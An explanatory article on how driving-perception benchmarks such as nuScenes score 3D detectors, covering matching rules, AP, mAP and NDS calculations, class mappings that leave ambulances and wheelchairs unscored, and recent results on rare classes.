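# How class lists, visibility filters and distance limits shape perception benchmarks for autonomous driving

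## How a driving detection benchmark produces a score

A perception benchmark for autonomous driving consists of sensor recordings from real drives, boxes that people have drawn around the objects in those recordings, and a formula that compares a program's output with the boxes. Researchers use it to rank detectors, which are programs that turn data from a vehicle's cameras, lidar or radar into a list of 3D boxes. Each box has a position, size, heading, object type and confidence between 0 and 1. In many designs, other software then predicts where the boxed objects will go and plans a path around them, so the path may not account for an object that has no box.

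The score covers only some of the objects on the road. Every benchmark has rules about which object types count, how much of an object the sensors must have picked up, and how far away it can be. These rules determine which of a detector's failures can lower its score.

### Sensors, boxes and keyframes

Cameras record edges and colour, which help distinguish a cyclist from a signpost, but an image gives only indirect evidence of distance. Lidar measures distance with laser pulses and returns a cloud of 3D points, which are accurately placed but thin out quickly with distance. Radar has a longer range and measures how fast an object is approaching or receding, but it produces fewer returns than lidar and locates objects less precisely. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) gives a typical range of 50 to 150 metres for lidar and 200 to 300 metres for radar. The two cars that recorded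 the nuScenes dataset each carried six cameras, five radars and one 32-beam lidar that turned 20 times a second.

Drawing boxes on all of that data would cost too much, so nuScenes has them for only two moments per second, called keyframes, at which camera and lidar data line up well. In each keyframe, annotators from the company Scale AI marked every object of 23 types. Each annotation includes the box's position, width, length and height, the direction it faces, and attributes such as whether a pedestrian is sitting or standing. The benchmark judges detectors against the full set of annotations, called the ground truth.

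Human annotators produce the ground truth, and checking it takes work. In *nuScenes Revisited*, a retrospective on the dataset, Fong, Liong and colleagues (2025) describe checking every object track by hand for errors in size, type, position and orientation. They also rendered each scene as a video, because an annotator can lose sight of the whole scene in an interactive editor, and found several missing annotations that way.

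KITTI, recorded in Karlsruhe and released in 2012, was the first large dataset to combine camera and lidar data with 3D boxes. It has about 200,000 boxes, all in the view ahead of the car. nuScenes (2019) has 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each from Boston and Singapore, with 1.4 million boxes on all sides of the car. Waymo Open, also from 2019, covers a similar amount of driving in the United States, but it has about 12 million boxes because its annotators labelled ten frames a second.

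Argoverse 2, released in 2021, has 1,000 annotated sequences from six American cities. It labels 30 object types, of which the benchmark scores 26 (Wilson, Qi and colleagues, 2023). TruckDrive, the newest of the five, is for lorries. It contains mostly highway driving recorded from a semi-truck and provides 3D boxes out to 400 metres (Ghilotti, Palladin and colleagues, 2026).

### When a detection counts as correct

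Nearly every detection score is based on two ratios: precision, the share of detections that match a real object, and recall, the share of real objects that are detected. A true positive is a detection that matches a real object, a false positive is a detection that matches nothing, and a false negative is a real object that no detection matches.

Precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives)

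Recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)

A detector that returns five boxes in a scene with four pedestrians, and finds three of the pedestrians, has a precision of 3/5 and a recall of 3/4. Raising the confidence threshold removes the less confident boxes, which usually raises precision and lowers recall.

The score depends on how a benchmark decides that a predicted box matches a labelled one. KITTI and Waymo Open use intersection over union (IoU), which is the volume the two boxes share divided by the total volume they cover. Waymo's *3D Detection* rules require an IoU of 0.7 for vehicles and 0.5 for pedestrians and cyclists. nuScenes uses the distance between the boxes' centres on the ground plane, and repeats the scoring calculation with limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres.

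Overlap matching and centre-distance matching differ most for small objects. Suppose a detector gets everything right except that it places its boxes 0.7 metres too far away. For a car 4.6 metres long, the predicted and true boxes share 3.9 metres of a combined 5.3 metres, so the overlap is 0.74 and the detection passes. For a pedestrian whose box is 0.7 metres deep, the overlap is zero, so overlap matching counts both a missed pedestrian and a false alarm. Under centre-distance matching, both detections pass at every limit except the strictest.

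Caesar and colleagues tested how the matching rule affects a ranking. They scored published camera and lidar detectors once with KITTI's overlap rule and once with a centre-distance threshold of 2 metres. Under the overlap rule, the camera detectors all scored zero for pedestrians and bicycles, so they could not be ranked on those classes. Under the distance rule, a camera detector called MonoDIS clearly outperformed the other camera methods, and on bicycles it also overtook both lidar detectors. That result is plausible because bicycles are thin and return few laser points. The overlap rule had hidden it by penalising the depth errors that camera methods tend to make.

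They conclude that centre distance is the better rule for ranking camera and lidar methods together. That seems right for ranking, but the 4-metre limit is lenient. A pedestrian box that is 3 metres off, which can be most of a lane, still passes at that limit. It fails at the other three, so it earns partial credit.

### Average precision by hand

Precision and recall describe a detector at one confidence threshold. Average precision (AP) summarises them across all thresholds for one object type. Suppose a frame contains four pedestrians, A to D, a detector returns five pedestrian boxes, and the match limit is 2 metres. The scoring program goes through the boxes from most to least confident and matches each to a pedestrian within 2 metres who is not already matched, if there is one. Argoverse's *3D Object Detection* guide describes the same procedure and adds that duplicates count as false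 positives.

| Confidence | What is within 2 metres | Result | Precision so far | Recall so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 | A | true positive | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/4 |
| 0.90 | B | true positive | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/4 |
| 0.70 | nothing | false positive | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/4 |
| 0.60 | C | true positive | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/4 |
| 0.40 | A, already taken | false positive | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/4 |

Each pedestrian is worth a quarter of the recall. AP adds up the precision at the moment the detector finds each one, with zero for a pedestrian it never finds, and divides by four:

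AP = (1.00 + 1.00 + 0.75 + 0) / 4 = 0.69

The zero is pedestrian D. The duplicate box on A costs nothing here, because it comes after the last pedestrian that the detector finds.

AP depends on the boxes' confidence scores as well as their positions. If the detector had returned the same five boxes but given the stray one the highest confidence, the precisions at A, B and C would have been 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4, and AP would have dropped to 0.48. A detector can therefore gain several points by ranking correct boxes above false ones more often, without finding any more objects.

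Benchmarks compute this sum differently. nuScenes leaves out the part of the curve where precision or recall is below 10%, because results there are noisy, and rescales the rest. This lowers the example's 0.69 to about 0.65 if the curve is drawn as steps. A real test also pools detections from thousands of frames before sorting them, so an overconfident false alarm in one scene can lower the precision measured at correct detections in all the others.

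### From ten classes to one number

KITTI's leaderboard lists results separately for each object type at three levels of difficulty, and never combined them into one score. According to Fong and colleagues, most papers compared only the results for cars at medium difficulty, and so ignored much of the dataset. They also point out that authors could choose whichever combination of object type and difficulty favoured their method.

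nuScenes was meant to avoid this. Its mean average precision (mAP) is the plain average of AP over ten scored classes and four distance limits, 40 values in all. Every class has the same weight in it, however many objects it contains. A detector that improves on bicycles gains as much as one that improves equally on cars, even though cars are far more common.

The headline number is the nuScenes detection score (NDS). Half of it is mAP. The other half comes from five errors that the scoring program measures on correct detections only, with a match limit of 2 metres:

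- translation: the distance between the centres, in metres
- scale: 1 minus the overlap, after lining up the two boxes in position and direction
- orientation: the difference in heading, in radians
- velocity: the difference in velocity, in metres per second
- attribute: the share of wrong attributes, such as "sitting" for a standing pedestrian

The program averages each error over the classes for which it makes sense (traffic cones, for example, have no velocity), and then computes

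NDS = (1/10) × [5 × mAP + Σ (1 − min(1, error))]

where the sum runs over the five errors. Caesar and colleagues give figures for two detectors that show what this adds. One is MonoDIS, the camera detector from the matching test. The other, PointPillars, uses lidar alone.

| | PointPillars (lidar) | MonoDIS (camera) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| mAP | 0.305 | 0.304 |
| Translation error | 0.52 | 0.74 |
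| Scale error | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Orientation error | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Velocity error | 0.32 | 1.55 |
| Attribute error | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| NDS | 0.453 | 0.384 |

For PointPillars, the sum is 0.48 + 0.71 + 0.50 + 0.68 + 0.63 = 3.00, and NDS is (1.525 + 3.00) / 10, or 0.453. For MonoDIS, the velocity error is above 1, so that term is zero. The sum is 0.26 + 0.74 + 0.45 + 0 + 0.87 = 2.32, and NDS is (1.52 + 2.32) / 10, or 0.384. Almost all of the difference in NDS comes from velocity, because PointPillars' better position estimates add about 0.02 relative to MonoDIS and its worse attribute estimates subtract about as much.

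Part of the reason is that the detectors had different input data. nuScenes allows a detector to use data from the half second before the moment being scored, and PointPillars used ten successive lidar sweeps. When Caesar and colleagues limited it to one sweep in a separate test on the validation scenes, its velocity error rose from 0.30 to 1.21 metres per second.

PointPillars and MonoDIS had nearly equal mAP but performed very differently on individual classes. PointPillars had an AP of 68% on cars and 60% on pedestrians, compared with 48% and 37% for MonoDIS. On bicycles, PointPillars had an AP of 1% and MonoDIS had 25%. PointPillars had the higher NDS, so anyone choosing by that score would have picked it even though it hardly ever detected bicycles.

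The NDS penalty for velocity error also stops growing once the average error reaches 1 metre per second, so average errors of 1.5 and 15 metres per second lower the score equally. The five errors cover only matched objects, so a pedestrian the detector misses does not affect them and lowers the score only through mAP.

Waymo Open ranks detectors by average precision, averaged over vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians, with less credit for a box that faces the wrong way. Argoverse 2 combines average precision with the errors in position, size and orientation into a single score. Scores from different benchmarks are therefore not comparable, even when their metrics have similar names.

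### Where the leading scores stand

The best entry in the 2019 nuScenes challenge, a lidar detector from Megvii, reached an NDS of 63.3 out of 100. *MV2DFusion* (2024) reported 76.7 for a single model that combines camera and lidar data, and 78.8 for an ensemble, which pools the output of several models and also runs them on altered copies of the input.

That 78.8 was still the highest test score in the comparison published in *MambaFusion* (Narayanan, Sai and colleagues, February 2026). The paper reports an NDS of 77.2 for its own single model, which would be a small advance on MV2DFusion's 76.7. However, the mAP of 0.747 and errors of 0.248, 0.232, 0.291, 0.221 and 0.118 printed next to that score give an NDS of about 76.3. The same calculation for MV2DFusion's single model gives its reported 76.7. Without an explanation for the difference, MV2DFusion's 2024 result looks safer to treat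 as the best for a single model.

Other recent work also suggests a plateau. *GaussianFusion* (July 2026) reports 74.0 on the validation scenes, where MV2DFusion had already reached 75.4. Fong and colleagues, who include members of the original nuScenes team, write that improvements in detection are slowing. Ghilotti and colleagues plotted the nuScenes and KITTI leaderboards over the years and found that gains were flattening and submissions were falling. The fall in submissions makes the plateau harder to interpret. Detectors may be close to the limit of what these recordings and labels allow, or researchers may have moved on to other problems. I would guess that both are partly true.

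Detection may be far from solved even when scores on one benchmark have plateaued. The best version of MV2DFusion reached an mAP of 73.9 on the nuScenes validation scenes, but a version trained on Argoverse 2 reached 48.6 on that dataset's validation scenes. The drop has several causes, since the sensors and cities differ, and Argoverse 2 also scores 26 object types rather than ten, at distances of up to 150 metres.

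### One pedestrian, from the road to the score

An object must meet a series of conditions before missing it can lower a detector's score. For example, pedestrian D, whom the detector missed in the worked example, might have been standing 30 metres ahead of a nuScenes car, half hidden by a parked van.

The sensors first have to record D. Here the camera captures D's head and shoulders, and a few lidar pulses hit them. If the van had hidden D completely, there would have been nothing to annotate. *Robust Fusion of Object-Level V2X for Learned 3D Object Detection* (2026), which studies vehicles that exchange information about the objects around them, notes that fully hidden road users are missing from nuScenes for this reason. The score therefore cannot reflect the benefit of hearing about such a person from another car.

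Next, an annotator has to draw a box around the object, and the box has to pass the dataset's checks. The nuScenes team discarded boxes that contained no lidar or radar points because they probably belonged to hidden or distant objects. Argoverse 2 also limited labelling by location, to objects on the mapped driveable area or within five metres of it.

D now has an annotation of the type "adult". The class mapping, the table that turns 23 annotated types into ten scored classes, assigns adults to "pedestrian", so D stays in. If the annotators had used the type "wheelchair", the mapping would have removed the box. D also passes the visibility filter, which in nuScenes requires at least one lidar or radar return, and is within the range limit at 30 metres, so it remains in the ground truth. The scoring program finds no pedestrian detection within 2 metres of D and records a miss.

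Many annotated objects are excluded before scoring. According to *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026), the nuScenes validation set has 6,019 keyframes and roughly 122,000 objects in range, or about 20 per keyframe. The dataset as a whole has about 35 boxes per keyframe. If the validation scenes are about as crowded as the rest, about two in five annotated boxes are excluded.

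A benchmark can score an object, ignore it or drop it, and this choice determines how detecting the object affects the result. If the object is *scored*, detecting it raises the detector's score and missing it lowers the score. If it is *ignored*, the program sets aside both the object and any detection on it, so the score doesn't change either way. nuScenes treats bicycle racks this way because its annotators did not box each bicycle in a rack separately. If the object is *dropped*, the program removes it from the ground truth but keeps the detection, which it can count as a false alarm.

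The worked example shows the size of the effect. Its detector missed D. Compare it with a second detector that returns the same five boxes plus one on D, with a confidence of 0.80:

| Treatment of D | AP if the detector misses D | AP if the detector finds D |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scored | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| Ignored | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Dropped | 0.92 | 0.87 |

D is the same person on the road in every row. A detector that finds D scores 26 points higher than one that misses D when the benchmark counts D, but 5 points lower when the benchmark drops D.

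The point filter can produce this last row in nuScenes. If a detector finds a person in a camera image who has no lidar or radar points, the ground truth has no box there, and the correct detection counts as a false positive. Fong and colleagues acknowledge the reverse case, in which some annotated objects are visible to lidar or radar but not to any camera, so a camera-only detector is penalized for missing objects it could not see. The dropped objects are the more awkward case for training, because a team that tunes its detector for the score has a reason to train it not to report whatever the benchmark leaves out.

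## Which object types are scored, merged or dropped

The nuScenes class mapping reduces 23 annotated types to ten scored classes. Because some types had only a handful of annotations, Caesar and colleagues merged similar types and removed those with fewer than 10,000 annotations. The mapping labels the removed types "void".

| Scored class | Annotated types in it | Annotations |
| --- | --- | --- |
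| Car | car | 493,322 |
| Pedestrian | adult (208,240), construction worker (9,161), child (2,066), police officer (727) | 220,194 |
| Barrier | barrier | 152,087 |
| Traffic cone | traffic cone | 97,959 |
| Truck | truck | 88,519 |
| Trailer | trailer | 24,860 |
| Bus | rigid bus (14,501), bendy bus (1,820) | 16,321 |
| Construction vehicle | construction vehicle | 14,671 |
| Motorcycle | motorcycle | 12,617 |
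| Bicycle | bicycle | 11,859 |
| Void | pushable or pullable object (24,605), debris (3,016), bicycle rack (2,713), stroller (1,072), animal (787), police car (638), wheelchair (503), personal mobility device (395), ambulance (49) | 33,778 |

The counts come from *NuScenes Dataset*, a data card that reproduces the dataset's published figures. Scale AI, which drew the boxes, lists eight of the types on its page *nuScenes by Motional*, and seven of its counts match. The eighth, for traffic cones, is 208,240, which is also the count for adults and looks like a copying error.

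The total is 1,166,187 boxes, fewer than the 1.4 million usually quoted for nuScenes, probably because the counts leave out the test scenes, whose annotations the nuScenes team keeps private. The training and validation scenes have 34,149 keyframes, or about 34 boxes per keyframe. At that rate, all 40,157 keyframes would contain about 1.37 million boxes.

The class mapping drops the void types, which make up only 2.9% of the boxes. The distance limit and the point filter remove far more of the roughly two in five boxes that nuScenes excludes. But the mapping removes every wheelchair and ambulance, even those right in front of the car, whereas the other two rules leave some objects of every scored class in the test.

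### The threshold and the judgement about similarity

The stated threshold of 10,000 annotations does not fully explain which object types are void. Pushable and pullable objects, such as shopping trolleys and wheeled bins, are void despite having 24,605 annotations, more than twice as many as bicycles. They make up almost three quarters of the void boxes. Perhaps the type was too mixed to make a useful class.

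The nuScenes team kept four object types with fewer than 10,000 annotations because it judged each one similar to a larger type. It merged children, construction workers and police officers with adults in the pedestrian class, and bendy buses with rigid buses. The team did not extend this reasoning to emergency vehicles, so police cars do not count as cars.

The mapping also treats people unevenly. The dataset's full labels put strollers, wheelchairs and personal mobility devices under "human.pedestrian", the same branch as adults and children. The mapping keeps four types from that branch and drops these three, which have 1,970 annotations in total.

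Weak sensor data does not seem to be the reason the benchmark leaves wheelchairs unscored. Dividing the data card's lidar point counts by its box counts gives an average of 24 points per box for wheelchairs and 22 for personal mobility devices, compared with 10 for adults and 5 for children. A few objects close to the car can raise such averages, so the figures do not prove that wheelchairs are easy to detect. But they give no sign that the lidar recorded wheelchairs worse than the people the benchmark scores.

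Fire engines also have no type of their own. Annotators presumably labeled them as trucks, in which case a detector's score drops when it misses a fire engine but not when it misses an ambulance.

### Forty-nine ambulances

At two keyframes per second, the 49 ambulance annotations equal about 25 seconds of one ambulance in view, out of 4.7 hours of annotated driving. They could all come from two encounters, since a 20-second scene has about 40 keyframes. The 638 police car annotations equal a little over five minutes of one car in view.

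Caesar and colleagues chose the 1,000 scenes by hand from about 15 hours of driving, partly to include rare object types. Their two examples are ambulances and animals, and the mapping drops both. Since the selection favoured scenes with ambulances, 25 seconds probably overstates how often the cars met one.

nuScenes has about 10,000 car annotations for every ambulance annotation. Caesar and colleagues compare this ratio with 1:36 in KITTI and present it as a reason for researchers to study rare types. Much of the difference comes from how finely each dataset divides objects into types. Among the ten scored nuScenes classes, the ratio of the rarest (bicycles) to the most common (cars) is 1:42, close to KITTI's. Ambulances may be just as rare in a dataset that labels them all as vehicles, but its class counts will not show this.

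### What a box on an ambulance does to the score

Detectors in the nuScenes benchmark must label each box with one of ten classes, none of which is ambulance. A detector will therefore either miss an ambulance or label it as something else, most likely a car or a truck.

nuScenes drops ambulances from scoring, so a detector isn't penalized for missing one. If the detector labels the ambulance as a car, however, the box counts as a false positive unless an unmatched annotated car is within the match limit, because nuScenes matches boxes separately for each class. The same applies to the truck class if the detector labels the ambulance as a truck.

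How a detector handles ambulances cannot noticeably change its score. Even if it labeled all 49 as cars, the false alarms would equal only 0.01% of the 493,322 real objects in the car class.

The penalty is larger for people, though still small. Suppose a detector labels every stroller, wheelchair and personal mobility device as a pedestrian, which is sensible because a car has to avoid them. If it is as confident about these boxes as about its other pedestrian boxes, they add about 0.9% to its pedestrian detections, and each counts as a false positive unless it matches a nearby pedestrian. A detector that reports none of these road users would score slightly better.

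The mapping can also affect what a detector learns. OpenMMLab's *Source code for mmdet3d.datasets.nuscenes_dataset*, which loads nuScenes into a popular training library, labels any type outside the ten classes −1, so a detector trained on that data gets no ambulances as examples of any class. If the rest of the training program treats unlabelled ambulances as background, it also penalises the detector for drawing boxes around them. The effect is probably slight because there are so few ambulances compared with 88,519 trucks, and many detectors would still box an ambulance as a truck because the two look alike. The effect could be stronger for pushable and pullable objects, because there are thousands of them.

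### Dropping, merging or adding a class

Take a detector with an mAP of 70% over the ten classes, and suppose that it misses every police car and every ambulance. There are 687 of them in the counts above. How much the misses cost depends on what the benchmark does with emergency vehicles:

| Treatment of emergency vehicles | Calculation | mAP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dropped | 10 × 70 / 10 | 70.0% |
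| Merged into car | 687 of 494,009 cars missed, or 0.14% | 69.99% |
| Scored as an eleventh class | (10 × 70 + 0) / 11 | 63.6% |

The calculation assumes that the other filters remove about the same share of every type. Merging puts emergency vehicles back into the ground truth, but it hardly changes the result. If a detector misses all of them, its AP on cars falls by about 0.14 points. Cars are one class in ten, so mAP falls by about 0.014 points. Leaderboards usually give one decimal place, so the difference would not show.

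Scored as a separate class, the same 687 objects would lower the detector's mAP by 6.4 points, and its headline score, NDS, would fall about as much. When a detector finds fewer than 10% of the objects in a class, nuScenes sets that class's errors for position, size, orientation, velocity and attributes to 1, the highest error that NDS counts. If the detector's five average errors were all 0.30 before the class was added, its NDS would fall from 70 to about 63.3. That drop is about three times the gap between MV2DFusion's single model and its ensemble.

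Scoring emergency vehicles as a separate class would still be a poor way to measure ambulance detection. Police cars make up 93% of the 687 examples in that class, so a detector could find every police car, miss every ambulance, and have 93% recall.

The pedestrian class has the same weakness. Children make up 0.9% of its annotations, so a detector that missed every child and did well on everyone else would lose only about one point of AP on pedestrians and a tenth of a point of mAP. A detector that missed one pedestrian in a hundred at random would score about the same. A manufacturer would need a separate result for children to distinguish the two.

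A benchmark that merges object types also does not penalize detectors for confusing them. In nuScenes, a detector's score does not drop if it cannot distinguish a police officer directing traffic from someone waiting for a bus, even though the officer can overrule a traffic light.

### How other datasets draw up their lists

Other benchmarks have made different choices, and an ambulance shows the differences well.

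| Dataset | Annotated types | Scored classes or groups | Where an ambulance belongs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| nuScenes | 23 | 10 | void |
| Waymo Open | 4 | 3 | vehicle |
| Argoverse 2 | 30 | 26 | a general vehicle class |
| TruckDrive | 85 | 9 | emergency vehicle |

Waymo has the shortest list. Its *2D Detection* rules for a camera challenge, like its 3D ranking, average over vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians and leave out signs, the fourth annotated type. An ambulance counts as a vehicle, so missing one matters as much as missing any other vehicle, which is an advantage over nuScenes. But the vehicle score doesn't show whether the detector missed ambulances or parked cars, and the detector never has to tell an ambulance from a van.

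Argoverse 2 has a much longer list, with separate classes for wheelchairs, strollers and dogs. Since the benchmark averages over 26 classes, a detector that never finds a wheelchair loses almost 4% of the maximum average precision. The list has no class for emergency vehicles. Argoverse defines "regular vehicle" as any conventionally sized passenger vehicle for carrying people and cargo, which includes a police car. An ambulance would fall under the same class or one of the classes for larger vehicles.

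TruckDrive has the most annotated object types, 85, which Ghilotti and colleagues regrouped into nine categories, including passenger cars, humans, two-wheeled vehicles, semi-trucks and traffic signs. The road obstructions category combines lost cargo, potholes and cones, whereas nuScenes drops debris and scores cones. Another category combines police cars, ambulances and road-construction vehicles because they can disrupt a vehicle's normal plan.

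That grouping is based on what the truck may have to do, and it includes emergency vehicles in the test. It is still coarse, since an ambulance coming up from behind and an excavator parked in a closed lane require different responses. A detector that handles road-construction vehicles well and ambulances badly could still score well on the combined category. Ghilotti and colleagues also put vulnerable road users into the broader categories, so the merging problem in the nuScenes pedestrian class applies here too.

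The *Mixed Signals* dataset (2025) has a category only for emergency response vehicles, including ambulances, fire trucks and police cars. This keeps them separate from construction vehicles and makes it clear how to classify fire trucks.

Two other nuScenes benchmarks reuse classes from the detection list, and both also leave out ambulances. According to Fong and colleagues, the benchmark for labelling individual lidar points has 32 annotated classes, which the official evaluation reduces to 16, ten of them objects. The tracking benchmark uses the ten detection classes except barriers, traffic cones and construction vehicles, which it leaves out because they are mostly static.

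### Whether rare types should count

The best argument for dropping a type is that a score based on a few objects is unstable. The counts include 49 ambulance boxes, and the validation scenes hold 18% of the counted keyframes. If the boxes were spread evenly, about nine would fall in the validation scenes, and detecting one more would raise recall on the class by 11 points. But the boxes on one ambulance come from consecutive keyframes, so the validation scenes may hold none of the 49 or nearly all of them. If ambulances made up a tenth or an eleventh of a leaderboard's score, the ranking of detectors would depend partly on luck.

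More driving could solve this, but at the rate found in the nuScenes scenes, reaching 10,000 annotations would take about 970 hours of annotated driving for ambulances, 94 hours for wheelchairs and 74 hours for police cars. Labelling more frames per second would reach the threshold sooner, but without adding any ambulances. Counting separate ambulances would be better than counting boxes, because successive boxes on one ambulance test nearly the same thing.

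Rare object types are a bigger problem because nuScenes mAP weights every class equally. If nuScenes had scored all 23 types separately, the nine it drops as void would have determined 39% of mAP with 2.9% of the boxes. Even if emergency vehicles were combined into one class, each of their boxes would count as much as 718 car boxes. This imbalance is a plausible reason for leaving these types out of the score.

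These arguments support keeping rare types out of the average, but not removing them from the ground truth, which causes problems of its own. nuScenes could have ignored ambulances as it ignores bicycle racks, so that a detector that boxed one as a truck would not be given a false positive. It could also have published recall and the number of objects for each void type next to the leaderboard, and let readers judge how reliable a result based on 49 boxes is. Neither change would have made the ranking less stable.

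Some evidence suggests that researchers neglect the classes a benchmark leaves out. Fong and colleagues write that the focus on cars in KITTI research left rare classes neglected. nuScenes weights its scored classes equally, which seems to have helped them. Caesar and colleagues report that the top methods in the 2019 challenge all showed their detectors rare classes more often during training. A team that wants a higher score has a reason to do this for bicycles, which have 11,859 annotations, but not for wheelchairs, which aren't scored.

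nuImages, a companion dataset of 93,000 camera images, offers a further hint. Its annotators marked whether an emergency vehicle's lights were flashing. Fong and colleagues think this would help a self-driving car, but they know of no study that trained a program to predict it. The absence of a score may not be the only reason. nuImages lacks an official division into training and validation images, and most researchers use it to prepare detectors for other tasks. Still, annotating something useful was evidently not enough to get people to work on it.

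Fong and colleagues want future datasets to focus more on rare cases. They write that such cases cause most accidents in autonomous driving, but they give no figures.

### Starting from what the vehicle has to do

One defence of a short class list is that another part of the system can make finer distinctions. Buehler (2023), in *Technically Speaking*, gives an example from the cars of Motional, the company behind nuScenes. Their sensors can track a vehicle approaching quickly from behind, measure its speed and classify it as a car or a truck, but they have not always been able to tell an emergency vehicle from a driver in a hurry. Motional added a second neural network that analyses camera images for this kind of context.

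This is a reasonable division of work, and it suggests that a detector can label an ambulance as a truck without causing trouble if another program recognises it later. But the second program probably needs the first to find the vehicle. If so, a benchmark for the first stage should count a missed ambulance as a missed vehicle by merging ambulances into the car or truck class. nuScenes drops them instead. The second stage would need its own test, in which a high score on cars could not make up for failures on ambulances.

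A class list based on driving requirements would treat finding an object and naming it separately. To avoid a collision, a car mainly needs to know that something is there, how big it is and how it is moving. The test would therefore include debris, animals, wheelchairs and everything else a car should not hit, whatever name the detector gives them. Having few annotations for an object type would make its result less precise, but would not be a reason to leave it out.

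Separating two object types matters when confusing them would lead to the wrong manoeuvre. By that standard, the nuScenes distinction between barriers and traffic cones looks less useful than some others, because both usually mark space that a car should stay out of. Together, the two classes make up a fifth of mAP. The list does not separate police officers from other pedestrians, although that difference can change who has the right of way.

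For an ambulance, the type alone may not be enough. A parked ambulance with its lights off is an obstacle much like a parked van, but other drivers may have to give way when its lights are flashing. The flashing-light label in nuImages matches that requirement more closely than an ambulance class would. A benchmark could score it as a vehicle attribute, as nuScenes already does with whether a pedestrian is sitting or standing. It would have to report the result separately, because the few vehicles with flashing lights would make almost no difference to an average over all vehicles.

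## How detectors perform on rare types when these are scored

The nuScenes team published the annotations that its benchmark drops, so other researchers could score detectors on them. In *Towards Long-Tailed 3D Detection*, Peri, Dave and colleagues (2022) replaced the ten scored classes with 18. In long-tailed data, a few types have very many examples and many types have few.

They split pedestrians into adults, children, construction workers and police officers. They also brought back strollers, debris, personal mobility devices such as scooters, and pushable or pullable objects, and added a class for emergency vehicles. The list still leaves out wheelchairs, animals and bicycle racks. Otherwise the scoring follows nuScenes, including its distance limit of at most 50 metres from the car.

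An average over all 18 classes would hide results for the rare ones, so they also reported three groups: classes with more than 50,000 annotations ("many"), those with 5,000 to 50,000 ("medium") and those with fewer than 5,000 ("few"). Six classes fall in the last group. *Long-Tailed 3D Detection via Multi-Modal Late-Fusion* (Ma, Peri and colleagues, 2023), a successor study since extended to detectors from 2026, gives the AP for each. *Generalized Few-Shot 3D Object Detection of LiDAR Point Cloud for Autonomous Driving* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) counts the distinct objects that the annotations represent.

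| Class | Distinct objects in the validation scenes | AP after plain retraining | AP with the best fusion method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Debris | 40 | 1.1 | 11.4 |
| Child | 19 | 0.1 | 32.1 |
| Stroller | 8 | 0.1 | 45.4 |
| Personal mobility device | 4 | 0.1 | 42.3 |
| Police officer | 3 | 1.3 | 16.1 |
| Emergency vehicle | 3 | 0.1 | 28.0 |

The plain retraining used CenterPoint, a popular lidar detector, which reached an AP of 81.2 on adults in the same test. The object counts are tiny, so every score in the table should be read with caution.

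### The first improvements, in 2022

The detector's design caused some of the near-zero scores. CenterPoint sorts classes into groups of similar shape and gives each group its own output layers. The 18-class version put strollers, debris, scooters, shopping trolleys and emergency vehicles into one group, although they have little in common. Peri and colleagues instead gave all classes one shared set of layers and each class only a thin final layer of its own. AP rose from 0.1 to 10.3 on emergency vehicles and from 0.1 to 4.3 on strollers, but stayed at 0.1 on children. Even on cars, it rose by almost six points.

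Next they used the nuScenes class hierarchy to give each object three labels during training, so a child was also labelled as a pedestrian and an object. This was meant to let the detector use features learned from common classes to detect related rare ones. At test time, they discarded the two broader labels. The average score over all 18 classes rose from 39.2 to 40.4 and the score for strollers reached 8.7, but the score for children did not change.

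Adding a camera made a larger difference. A stroller at 20 metres may return only a small cluster of lidar points, which people also find hard to recognise, so the lidar detector confidently labelled many other things as strollers. Peri and colleagues kept a lidar detection only if a camera detector had reported something similar within a set distance. This raised AP to 31.6 for strollers and 5.3 for children, but the average for the "few" group was still only 9.4.

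### Where rare-class detection stands now

Ma and colleagues kept the two separate detectors but combined their outputs differently. Their camera detector draws 2D boxes in the image and doesn't estimate distance. They project the lidar boxes onto the image and match them to the camera boxes by overlap. If the classes in a matched pair differ, the lidar box takes the camera box's class and confidence. They discard camera boxes that match no lidar box, and reduce the confidence of lidar boxes that match no camera box.

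When the names agree, they combine the two confidences:

P(class | camera, lidar) ∝ P(class | camera) × P(class | lidar) / P(class)

Suppose the camera detector gives a 30% chance that an object is a stroller, the lidar detector gives 20%, and 1% of objects are strollers. Both estimates are far above 1%, so together they are strong evidence that the object is a stroller. If "stroller" and "not a stroller" are the only options, the combined probability is 91%. This calculation assumes that the two detectors err independently for a given class, which is doubtful when the same parked van hides an object from both sensors.

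| Detector | Many | Medium | Few |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CenterPoint with shared output layers (lidar) | 76.4 | 43.1 | 3.5 |
| CenterPoint with class hierarchy and camera filter | 77.1 | 49.0 | 9.4 |
| CCF (camera and lidar) | 79.8 | 56.2 | 9.2 |
| FOMO-3D (camera and lidar) | 79.9 | 59.6 | 27.6 |
| CenterPoint fused with Co-DINO, a camera detector | 80.7 | 64.0 | 29.2 |

CCF, a 2026 detector not designed for rare classes, does well on common ones, but its score of 9.2 on the "few" group is no better than that of the simple filter from 2022. Progress on common classes has evidently not carried over to rare ones by itself.

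*FOMO-3D* (Yang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) takes the extra knowledge from outside driving data. The detector, developed at the self-driving company Waabi, uses OWLv2, a vision-language model that finds objects in an image from a written description. OWLv2's training data contains more than 10 billion pairs of images and text, so it probably includes far more strollers than any driving dataset. A second model estimates the distance of every pixel. FOMO-3D uses these distances and the lidar data to turn OWLv2's 2D boxes into 3D boxes, so it can add objects that its lidar branch missed.

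To test whether OWLv2 was responsible for the gain, Yang and colleagues replaced it with DETR, a camera detector trained on nuImages, and the "few" score fell from 27.6 to 12.2. The drop is good evidence that outside data helps, but DETR's older, weaker design may also have contributed. Ma and colleagues got 29.2 with Co-DINO, a conventional camera detector, and 26.0 with Grounding DINO, a vision-language model. A strong conventional detector with enough training data seems to do about as well as a vision-language model.

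The 29.2 may be too high, because Ma and colleagues tuned several settings for each class to maximise its AP on "the validation set", apparently the same scenes on which they report results. The steps that depend on this tuning raised the "few" score from 23.5 to 29.2, and without them FOMO-3D would be ahead.

Neither method is fast enough to use in a moving car. Yang and colleagues say that FOMO-3D does not run in real time and suggest using it to label recordings. The Co-DINO combination processes fewer than three frames a second (360 milliseconds each) on a workstation graphics card, even when its two detectors run in parallel.

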